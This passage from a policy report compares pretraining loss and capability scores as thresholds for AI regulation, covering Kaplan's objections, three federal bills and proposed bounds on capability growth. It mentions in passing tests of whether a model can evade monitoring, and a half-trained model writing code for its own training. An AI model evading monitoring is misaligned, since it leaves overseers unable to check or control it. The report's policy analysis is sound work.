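The second model would appear to be almost at Pachocki's window and the first far from it. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. The developers would also have to use the same text, which they currently don't. OpenAI measured its models on its own computer code and Anthropic on its own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights. An independent body could keep a secret set of new texts and run every model on it. It would have to replace the texts regularly, because a model that had seen them in training would get an unfairly low loss.

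### Kaplan's objections

In a post replying to Pachocki, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and supported sharing such data, but thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table gives his figures, which *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports along with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

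| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The Claude and GPT losses are on different scales, so they can only be compared within each family. Among the OpenAI models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to show the least a model can do, but not the most.

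His second objection, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), is that developers can change the number, for example by altering the mix of training data or the format of the evaluation. Shared texts and a fixed procedure would help with the format but less with the training mix, since a company could leave out the kind of material on which the regulator measures loss and train the model on it later.

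The third concerns incentives, because a limit on pretraining could push developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be harder to align with what people want. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions a further problem from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the time at the limit to find better training methods and then advance quickly once it was lifted.

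The figures make a strong case against using loss alone, but most come from a period when reinforcement learning was producing the largest gains. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved substantially from GPT-5.3 onwards. Loss would have been a poor guide to progress in 2024 and a better one in 2026. Pachocki had also proposed limits based on both loss and other measurements, so his position is closer to Kaplan's than the argument about the Sonnets suggests.

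Kaplan proposed three measures in place of a single limit: a capability score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. For models that outsiders cannot use, auditors inside the companies would check the results. Together the three measures would identify a model like o3, which loss and operations might both miss. They do badly on California's criteria, because a company could not apply the first two until it had trained the model, and only people inside the company could estimate the third. They seem better suited to deciding what a company must do next than which companies a law covers.

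A legislature could still use compute or spending for that first decision and apply the other measures afterwards, as Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024. The first threshold would then have to be low enough to include efficient models. If the rules applied to all of a covered company's models, whatever their compute, the company in the first example could no longer leave B out of its framework.

### Three federal proposals

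By early December, Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

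| Proposal | Who evaluates models | What the government controls | Does internal use trigger the main check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verification organisations | It can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards | In the July text, internal use was not deployment, though other duties covered it |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | The approval requirement concerns release |
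| SAFE AI draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce can block release | Yes, evaluators test models before internal or external deployment |

The choice of covered models matters more in these proposals than in the state laws because the consequences are heavier. SB 53 exempts models below its line from a published report, whereas a licensing system like MONITOR's would exempt them from needing permission. A bill that kept the July FRONTIER Act's line of 10^26 would leave most of the Claude models released in 2026 outside any check that applied only to frontier models. A lower line would cover them but also require more companies to wait for approval, including some whose models were far from the best.

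Rules on internal use now affect real models as well as hypothetical ones. The lowest point on Anthropic's loss curve is its most capable internally deployed system, which it has not released, and OpenAI's data also include an internal model. Under a rule that applies at release, a company could use such a model for months to write code or do research before anyone had to approve it. The SAFE AI draft would require tests before that use began, so it is the only one of the three whose main check would clearly cover the hypothetical laboratory that designs materials with an unreleased model, provided the model met the draft's definition.

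Testing before internal deployment needs its own definition. Engineers run a model many times during training to see whether it works, and a law could hardly require a full government evaluation before each run. New York's first RAISE Act avoided this problem by exempting training and evaluation. Cases between these exempt uses and internal deployment are harder, such as when a half-trained model writes the code for the rest of its own training.

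### Bounds on growth

The SAFE AI draft is also the first federal proposal to deal directly with the speed of progress. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources they use to develop frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this oversight power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

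The clause gives CAISI a power without fixing a number, and its effect would depend on how CAISI measured growth. Between GPT-4o and o3, for example, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by only about 0.002, but the capability score rose by 22 points. A limit on how fast loss could fall would not have slowed o3, while a limit of ten points a year on the score's growth would have delayed it. CAISI would also have to decide whether to compare a new model with the same company's previous model or with the best from any company. Comparing it with the best from any company would let a company that had fallen behind catch up, which the other comparison might not.

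A company might also exceed a bound on capabilities by accident, because it cannot be sure how capable a model will be until it has trained it. CAISI would then need a rule for what happens to the finished model, such as a ban on using it until the permitted level rises.

Bounds on inputs avoid this, because a company can control its spending on computing in advance. They require a definition of which computing counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set out three requirements for such a definition:

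- Restricting the computing that counts should slow AI progress substantially.
- This should hold even if companies rename or rearrange their work to avoid the limit.
- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

Counting all of a company's work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition so that companies can spend their remaining computing on safety research and outsiders keep their access to the models. They would rather include some harmless work by mistake than leave out work that speeds up AI, and they ignore activities that need little computing. If officials found the categories too hard to apply, they would start counting narrow safety work or product development as well.

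That last exclusion of small activities is reasonable for a limit on computing, but a small experiment can lead to a method that makes every later training run more efficient, which is how models came to fall below the 10^26 line. A limit that required meaningful human oversight might cover such experiments, if "meaningful" meant more than an employee approving thousands of them a day.

The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate Cotra and colleagues measured after February 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss would fall by about 0.23 in those 18 months, more than it would have fallen in ten years at the earlier rate.
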